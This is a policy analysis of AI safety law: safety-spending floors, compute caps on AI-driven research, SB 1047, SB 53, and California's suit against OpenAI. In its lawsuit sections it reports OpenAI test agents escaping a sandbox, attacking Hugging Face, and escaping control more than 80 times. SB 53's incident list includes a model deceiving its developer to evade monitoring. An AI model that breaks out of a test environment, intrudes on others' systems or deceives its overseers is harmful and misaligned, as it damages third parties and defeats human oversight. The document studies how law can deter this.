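In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted safety funding to be comparable to capability funding, and did not derive the fraction from an estimate of how much risk it would remove. "Ethical use" is a broad category, so a company could count much work unrelated to catastrophic risk toward the target. Gillian Hadfield, one of the signatories, later advised California on its November 2026 plan.

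OpenAI had already made a promise of this kind. In July 2023 it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by that date to this work over the next four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never come close to giving it 20 percent.

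Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the pledged compute would have shrunk quickly as a share of the company's total. If that total tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 percent of it after three years. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, and OpenAI published no accounts of it, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people left and talked. Becker's reporting and verification requirements would address this second problem, but his bill would keep the safety share from shrinking only if it recalculates the required amount each year from the current budget.

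### Three ways to reach 20 percent

A developer that spends $1.5 billion of a $10 billion research budget on safety would fall $500 million short of a 20 percent minimum. To comply, it could do more safety work, relabel existing work as safety, or cut other research.

| Response | Total research | Reported safety research | Actual safety research | Actual other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10bn | $1.5bn (15%) | $1.5bn | $8.5bn |
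| Move $500m from other research | $10bn | $2bn (20%) | $2bn | $8bn |
| Add safety research on top | $10.625bn | $2.125bn (20%) | $2.125bn | $8.5bn |
| Relabel $500m | $10bn | $2bn (20%) | $1.5bn | $8.5bn |
| Cut the total | $7.5bn | $1.5bn (20%) | $1.5bn | $6bn |

Adding safety work on top of the existing budget costs $625 million because each new dollar also raises the total from which the required share is calculated. After that, every further dollar of other research requires another 25 cents of safety research. The floor therefore works like a 25 percent charge on capability research that the company pays to its own safety teams. With the one-third share that Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues proposed, the charge would be 50 percent. This charge can slow capability research a little, and the floor also makes safety research grow along with the developer's other research.

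Few developers would cut their total research spending to comply. This one would have to give up $2.5 billion of capability research to avoid moving $500 million to safety. But it could reduce the total on paper by reclassifying $2.5 billion of research as product engineering, or by having an affiliate do the research. A law would therefore need to define total research spending as carefully as it defines safety.

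Relabelling other work as safety research is much easier, since relabelling $500 million would be enough to meet the floor. If the share of relabelled work matched the 24.2 percent estimated for China's research tax cut, about $484 million of this developer's reported $2 billion in safety research would be relabelled. The developer would have met the floor by adding only $16 million of real safety research.

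The floor also has no effect on a developer that already spends 20 percent, and it could lead one that spends more to cut back. A company that spends 25 percent partly to reassure the public might decide that meeting the legal standard is reassuring enough.

### Research that serves both purposes

Some research makes a model both safer and more useful, so it is unclear how much of it should count toward the required share. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of AI safety research. It later helped make chatbots worth paying for.

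Suppose the example developer spends $1 billion on research that serves only safety and another $1 billion on research that serves safety and capability equally. Counting half of the mixed work gives the $1.5 billion figure. If the law counted all of it, the developer would already be at 20 percent and would not have to change its spending. If the law counted none of it, as Anthropic did with such work in its own compute figures, the developer would be at 10 percent and would need to move $1 billion into safety research.

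The definition can therefore matter more than the percentage. A 12 percent floor that excluded mixed work would make this developer move $200 million into research that serves only safety, while a 20 percent floor that included mixed work would not require it to change its spending.

A strict definition would exclude safety techniques that also improve a product, which are the ones companies are most likely to adopt. A developer below the floor would then have a reason to move researchers from a technique it would use in every model to one it might never deploy. But developers already have commercial reasons to do this mixed work, and a floor should mainly add the work they would otherwise neglect. Counting mixed work at a low fixed rate, such as a quarter, would be a reasonable compromise, though an auditor would still have to decide which projects are mixed.

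### Dollars, staff or compute

KALW describes Becker's requirement as a percentage of developers' research, which could mean a percentage of money, people or computing power. These percentages can be very different. Suppose a developer has a $10 billion research budget, spends $8 billion of it on compute and $2 billion on staff, and pays all its researchers the same. If its safety teams use $1 billion of the compute and receive $500 million of the pay, safety accounts for 15% of the money, 25% of the people and 12.5% of the computing power.

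| Measure | Safety share | Meets a 20% floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25% | Yes |
| Dollars | 15% | No |
| Compute | 12.5% | No |

Measuring the share in dollars covers every kind of research expense, and companies already keep audited accounts in dollars. But prices can change without any change in the work. If this developer raised its safety staff's pay by 125 percent, it would spend another $625 million and reach the 20 percent floor without an extra hour of research. Competition for scarce safety researchers could also raise their pay, though by less. A developer that owns its chips also has to decide what to charge each team for using them, and it could increase its reported safety spending by charging the safety team more.

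Measuring staff time avoids these problems with prices, and some companies track it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. Part of the rise came from new hires and part from existing researchers changing their focus. Growth picked up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The increase is encouraging, but it doesn't show that safety's share of research grew. If all research at OpenAI had grown by 77 percent, that share would have stayed the same.

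Staff time also leaves out the growing part of research that AI agents do. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At the median rate, 250 working days of use would come to $600,000, comparable to a generous salary. If a floor counted only staff time, a company could keep a quarter of its researchers on safety and give nearly all of its agents to the capability teams without lowering its measured share of safety research.

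Measuring research in compute counts the work done by AI agents. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that third parties verify the reports. He wants this mainly as a first step toward slowing AI development, since a company could evade almost any limit on research by doing the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors. His reasoning also applies to a required minimum share for safety, because an auditor who checks only the safety team's chips cannot know the company's total compute.

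A longer proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), describes how the accounting could work. Each company would keep a database of every job run on its chips, recording the chip type, the hours used, who ran the job, and the model and data involved. The company would then weight the hours, because newer chips do more work per hour, and classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, and propose further auditing to make it more reliable.

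Measuring safety work by compute undercounts some good research, such as interpretability work on small models, that needs little of it. A developer might also meet a compute floor by favouring safety projects that use a lot of machine time, or by running the same test thousands of times more than necessary. Compute is still probably the best single measure for frontier developers, because it is hard to inflate through salaries and machines record its use automatically. A sensible law would also require these developers to report the money and staff they devote to safety, so that regulators could question unusual gaps between the three measures.

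### The rule for health insurers

The closest precedent in American law is a spending rule in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Health insurers in the individual and small-group markets must spend at least 80 percent of premiums, after certain taxes and fees, on medical care and quality improvement. The minimum for large employers' plans is 85 percent. Compliance is now measured over three years, and an insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. The first rebates, in 2012, totaled about $1.1 billion.

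The rebate is a good design because an insurer that misses the minimum owes exactly what it failed to spend. The insurer can't profit from the shortfall, and the regulator doesn't need to work out the right fine. In the AI example, a similar rule would make the developer pay $500 million if it spent nothing on safety research. The money could go to outside safety researchers, since no one can send a rebate to the people a future accident might harm.

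Insurers reached the required ratio by spending more on claims, although the rule's supporters had expected those with high margins to lower their premiums. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, compared insurers that had been below the minimum with those already above it. Medical claims rose nearly dollar for dollar with the shortfall, by 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market, while premiums did not change. Some of the extra spending may have bought better care, but an insurer that no longer gains from keeping costs down also has less reason to bargain with hospitals.

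This is partly good news for AI, since a floor is meant to raise spending and the insurers' spending rose. But the rule gave insurers no reason to get value for the extra money. A developer below its floor would similarly have little reason to resist a pay demand from its safety staff or question the price of an outside evaluation.

The analogy is weakest on which spending qualifies. Most of an insurer's qualifying spending pays doctors and hospitals for treating particular patients, which leaves bills that regulators can check. Some insurers own clinics and can pay them generously while keeping the profit in the group, but patients still receive treatment. Safety research is mostly internal work, often with no invoice. All qualifying spending under an AI floor would therefore resemble the insurance rule's quality improvement category, which has typically been less than 1 percent of premiums.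 Regulators had trouble with even that small category. For a time they let insurers claim a flat 0.8 percent of premiums without tracking the spending, and in 2022 they tightened the definition because some insurers were including overhead.

Premiums are also a more reliable base than research budgets, because a company can decide for itself what counts as research, whereas customers pay premiums and both sides have a record of the payment.

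### California's proposed cap

California's November plan would let the state limit a dangerous research activity, recursive self-improvement, rather than require more of a desirable one. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the plan with advice from the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Hadfield.

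Wiblin describes a plan that would require companies to report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable, so developers would have to report first and might never face a cap. Wiblin strongly supports the plan, which he discusses in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an episode of the podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned with AI risk.

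The rest of the plan includes state safety standards, testing by licensed outside evaluators and emergency shutdown orders. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, said he would move quickly to put incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap when he welcomed the report. But in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January, and they think a limit on research's share of compute could pass early in the year.

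The industry has been surprisingly receptive to reporting. OpenAI believes the law should require laboratories to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has proposed publishing its own compute allocation, and expects its figures to change if the industry agrees to slow down. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation. None of this amounts to support for a government-imposed cap.

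### A floor compared with a cap

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has proposed limiting the share of compute a company can use for capability research, whether people or AI systems do the research (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). The developer in the proposal's illustrative example starts with 64 percent of its compute in capability research and 4 percent in other research, which Larsen and Dean equate with safety. Safety therefore receives about 6 percent of that developer's research compute, close to Anthropic's reported figure.

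The middle column below shows the same developer under a 20 percent safety floor, assuming its total research stays the same. The last column is Larsen and Dean's example of the company after it shifts compute away from capability research. Their percentages do not quite add up to 100.

| Use of compute | At the start | With a 20% safety floor | After their reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 54.4% | 19% |
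| Safety research | 4% | 13.6% | 11% |
| Filters that screen for misuse | 4% | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 7% |

The floor produces more safety research than the reallocation but leaves most capability research in place, or all of it if the developer takes the extra safety compute from serving customers. The reallocation cuts capability research by 70 percent and sends most of the freed compute to customers. A legislator who thinks safety research is underfunded should prefer the floor. One who thinks capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can make them safe should prefer the cap, because more safety research may not help if it arrives too late.

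Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems do the research) by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent disaster and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. The estimate depends on contested assumptions about how much AI systems would speed up research, so it is a weak basis for choosing a percentage.

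Measurement error also matters less for a cap on capability research than for a minimum on safety research. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could hold errors to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, an auditor could still tell that a developer using 64 percent for capability research was far over a 20 percent cap. But the error would be larger than the developer's entire safety share, so the auditor could not be sure whether safety research took 4 percent or 10.

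California's version would be harder to define than Larsen and Dean's, because it depends on who does the research. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded without help on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, while people remain central to the work as a whole. If a researcher sets a goal in the morning and agents run experiments until evening, a company could call the day's work human research with AI assistance. Wiblin acknowledges that the law must define AI research so that companies cannot evade it by relabelling. Companies would stretch the definition of human research under this cap, just as they would stretch the definition of safety research under a floor.

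The two rules could also conflict. An AI agent that searches for flaws in another model's safeguards is doing safety research, which a floor would reward, and AI research, which California's cap might restrict. Exempting safety research from the cap would solve this but would bring back the relabelling problem. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, instead suggests identifying the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources from those activities to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. This would spare useful research, but somebody would have to set the thresholds before the danger was obvious.

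Both tools have a weakness because they use percentages. If a developer under a 15 percent cap doubles its total compute, it can double its capability research and still comply. It might even buy chips for serving customers partly so that it can do more research. Under a floor, a company that halved its research budget could halve its safety research too, even if it kept selling the same risky model. A limit on the absolute amount of compute would close the loophole in the cap, but it would restrict large companies first and need frequent revision as chips improved.

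Competition is the most serious objection to the cap. A company that obeys it may fall behind a foreign company that does not, and California could then lose influence over the most capable systems. Wiblin replies that companies could not move their researchers out of California within months, and that the state can, with some limits, regulate companies that merely do business there. His reply is convincing for the next year or two, but less so for a permanent rule. A floor slows a developer much less than a cap does.

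Companies might also sue. Wiblin expects them to challenge the plan on free speech grounds and for reaching beyond California's borders, and they could make the same arguments against Becker's public reporting requirement. The law could also take effect too late if recursive self-improvement comes soon. By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect when signed but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

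## SB 1047: California's vetoed duty of care

Two years before Becker announced his spending floor, California's legislature passed a bill that would have let AI developers decide how much to spend on safety but made them liable in court for carelessness. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. Opposition to the bill grew over the next six months. Only one senator voted against an early version, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), while nine voted against the final one. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

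### What the final text required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) such a model would also have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

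The bill addressed "critical harm", its version of catastrophic risk. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

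Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification
- build the ability to shut down the training and every copy under its control
- write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol, including tests for dangerous abilities and the conditions for a shutdown
- take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm

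Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, add safeguards, and keep records that would let an outsider repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

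The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask for an injunction, damages and punitive damages. Civil penalties were available only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This harm did not have to reach $500 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. The bill gave victims no new right to sue and did not change their rights under existing law.

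### How a duty of care makes precaution pay

Under a duty of care, a developer pays for an accident only if it was careless. American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could expect to prevent.

cost of precaution < fall in probability × size of loss

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run. It could spend another $5 million on safeguards that cut the chance of a cyberattack on a power grid, one that would cause $2 billion in damage, from 2 percent to 1 percent. The safeguards would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so leaving them out would be careless.

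The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $10 million. If the state could collect it only after an attack, the expected penalty for carelessness would be $200,000, far less than the safeguards cost. The 30 percent penalty for a later violation would raise the expected penalty to only $600,000.

Ordinary damages are a much stronger incentive because they grow with the harm. Suppose the developer would have to pay 20 percent of the loss, or $400 million, because some victims cannot prove what caused their losses and others never sue. Without the safeguards, its expected damages are $8 million. If it spends $5 million on the safeguards, it owes nothing even if the attack still happens, so it adds them. If it had to pay 20 percent whether or not it was careful, the safeguards would reduce its expected damages by only $4 million, less than they cost, and it would leave them out.

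| What the law imposes | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards | Adds them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m penalty for carelessness, only after an attack | $0.2m | $5m | No |
| $30m penalty for carelessness, only after an attack | $0.6m | $5m | No |
| $10m penalty for carelessness, 60% chance the state sues before any attack | $6m | $5m | Yes |
| $400m damages, only if careless | $8m | $5m | Yes |
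| $400m damages, careless or not | $8m | $9m | No |

A modest penalty imposed before harm occurs can work because the state is much more likely to find a missing safeguard than the developer is to suffer a catastrophe. But a court would have to judge the risk without an accident to learn from, and it might punish a developer for omitting a useless safeguard.

A court knows more after an accident, but the victims have already suffered, and a developer with less than $250 million to lose would still save money by skipping the safeguards. SB 1047 would have addressed part of this problem. It would have let courts make all of a company's affiliates pay if the company had split itself up to avoid liability, and it would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers.

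Training cost is a convenient basis for penalties because developers can calculate it from their records and it tends to rise with a model's power. But it does not measure how much harm the model did. A developer that trained an equally dangerous model at half the cost would face half the maximum penalty.

A duty of care also depends on courts setting the right standard. Under SB 1047, courts would have had to consider how good a developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could not escape liability just by being as careless as its competitors. But if every protocol were weak, a plaintiff would find it harder to prove that one of them was unreasonable.

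### What the August amendments changed

Under an earlier version of the bill, the state could seek large penalties even if nobody had suffered harm. Anthropic (2024) objected to this in a July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It argued that the field was too new for officials to know which precautions work, and said it had found its own safety policy ambiguous in many places when first applying it to a product launch.

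Anthropic wanted the law to let companies write their own protocols and make a company share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. It thought this would appeal to sceptics, who could ignore risks they did not believe in but would share liability if they were wrong. This is the weakest part of its argument, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company.

The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) credits some of the changes to Anthropic, but the final text does not include everything Anthropic requested in its letter.

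| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Allow enforcement before harm only for a missing or ignored protocol, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Limits penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat, but allows injunctions for any violation |
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Included |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Replaces it with a nine-member board inside an existing agency |
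| Drop rules on uniform prices for computing power | Dropped |
| Let developers decide what their protocols contain | Keeps a list of required contents |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Keeps them |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Keeps the 72-hour limit |

Other amendments removed the criminal penalty for lying to the state, in response to complaints that founders could go to prison over paperwork. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, since critics had objected that nobody can guarantee what a model will do. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning reassured start-ups that small changes to someone else's model would not bring them under the law.

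Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* lists the attorney general's reduced power to sue over negligent safety practices among the significant concessions the industry won from Wiener. In the example, the change would cut the expected penalty for carelessness from $6 million to $200,000, unless the state could show an imminent threat. Most of the financial pressure on developers would then have to come from damages.

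The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a release before anyone was hurt. If the developer in the example had $1 billion in yearly sales, losing a month of sales to an injunction would cost it about $83 million, eight times the maximum first penalty. So the amended bill kept much of its power to deter carelessness before harm occurred, if the attorney general found out in time.

### Who supported it and who did not

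The amendments narrowly won over Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain.

OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter the same day, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate the national security risks of AI and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a developer could not escape it by moving its headquarters. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision.

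Google argued that the bill would make California an unattractive place to develop AI. Meta, which at the time published its most capable models for anyone to download, said the bill relied on standards that did not exist and would discourage companies from releasing models openly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and the start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a letter from founders who wanted the law to punish people who misuse a model, rather than the company that built it.

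Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, similarly argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared AI to the electric motor, which can power a blender or a guided bomb. Anthropic's July letter contains a good reply. A laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop a terrorist from planning an attack on one of its laptops, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

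This reply is weaker for open models, because users can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would make developers liable for misuse they could not control and would hurt academics who depend on open models. The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. But developers still had to consider how other people might modify their models, which could make them cautious about publishing very capable ones. The definition of a modified copy was also badly drafted. Read literally, it excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, although such fine-tuning is the cheapest way to remove a model's safeguards.

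Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, supported the bill and called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it, including people at companies that opposed it. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, called it a tough decision but said that California should probably pass the bill. Senator Scott Wiener described it as a light-touch measure in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. That was largely accurate for companies that already had safety policies, since the bill mainly added audits, reporting and the risk of a lawsuit.

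### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the argument that only the federal government should deal with these risks. He objected instead to how the bill chose which models to regulate.

His main argument was that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable concern. Three months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a very capable model, and put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million. The bill would have let the state lower the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, so the state could not have extended it to a model like V3. But this is a reason to add dangerous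 small models to the law, not to veto it, which left the large ones uncovered too.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. Regulating models by how they are used suits one that screens loan applications, but it works less well for bioweapons and cyberattacks, where the danger comes from what the model can do. A large model with no dangerous abilities would have needed few safeguards under SB 1047, though its developer would still have had to pay for the protocol and the audit.

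Newsom wanted regulation to be based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading and to keep pace with the technology. A duty of care is quite good at keeping pace, since what counts as reasonable changes as developers learn more. The bill also required a yearly review of each protocol. Newsom's argument is stronger against the bill's fixed list of what each protocol had to contain, which was less flexible.

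His final concern was that the bill could hold back useful innovation. The $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all start-ups from direct regulation, but they could still have suffered if large developers had released fewer open models.

*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes the veto as a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li and Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, to recommend an alternative. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

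### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal liability bill. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue a developer over a defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product. They could also sue over an unreasonably dangerous product, even if the developer had taken care. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue too. Developers could not use contract terms to waive users' rights, and states could pass stronger protections.

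The bill sets no minimum training cost and does not require harm to be catastrophic, so it would apply to the chatbot injuries already being litigated. Liability is best at deterring traceable, moderate harms like these.

It would do less to prevent catastrophes, because it requires no safety protocol, audit or shutdown capability. Product liability law also generally deals with products that a company has sold or distributed, so it may not help someone harmed by a model that escaped during testing.

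### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that kind of escape on 16 November 2026. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

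The suit makes two claims under existing law. In the first, Bonta says OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about its safeguards and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

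Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities in the suit would owe a total of $400,000, which would hardly matter to them. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused property damage or theft could have brought a penalty of up to $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

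Penalties for deception could be much larger, because a misleading statement can reach many people and a court may count each communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court made paint companies pay under nuisance law to deal with lead paint in homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to a company's sale of opioids. OpenAI could argue that its testing has great social value and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on either of Bonta's claims.

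OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). That may be true, but it is a weak defence, because if several companies run dangerous tests without adequate monitoring, all of them may be careless. Bonta compared AI to a car or a toy and said that nobody should build or test something that can hurt people without proper safeguards.

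SB 1047 might not have covered every part of the Hugging Face attack either. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the attack happened during a test. But before training began, OpenAI would still have had to put adequate cybersecurity and a shutdown capability in place and take reasonable care.

The bill would also have given the attorney general far more information. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Under SB 1047 he could have demanded the company's full safety protocol and audit report. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report any escape that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

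Other states are using existing law against OpenAI too. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight had already sued over harm from ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*, Florida's case treats the chatbot as both a defective product and a public nuisance, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

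These suits show that a state can bring a case without a special AI statute, but they may also lead developers to say less about safety. Bonta's deception claim depends on what OpenAI promised, so a company that ran the same tests but promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception. Developers could not stay silent if a law required them to publish their safety practices.

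## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

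The approach comes from the expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended policy based on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in the wrong policy, but waiting leaves the public exposed. A disclosure law lets companies choose their own safety methods and gives the government evidence for later rules.

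### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch" in its analysis.

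The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

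A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. But the law sets no standard for what the developer commits to in the framework. For example, the developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it may answer that it uses none.

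With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Frontier developers with less revenue publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the full versions for five years. A large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments for models used inside the company, normally every three months.

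All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or injury
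- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The law also protects employees who report a serious catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A product engineer who learned of a skipped safety test would not be covered. California's general whistleblower law should still protect her if she reported illegal conduct, so the gap mainly affects employees who report conduct that is dangerous but legal.

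A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### What the bills lost before signature

SB 53 began as a smaller bill that would have protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0. Wiener added the disclosure rules in July 2025 and announced them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). That version would have required developers to report incidents to the attorney general and included contractors in its whistleblower protections.

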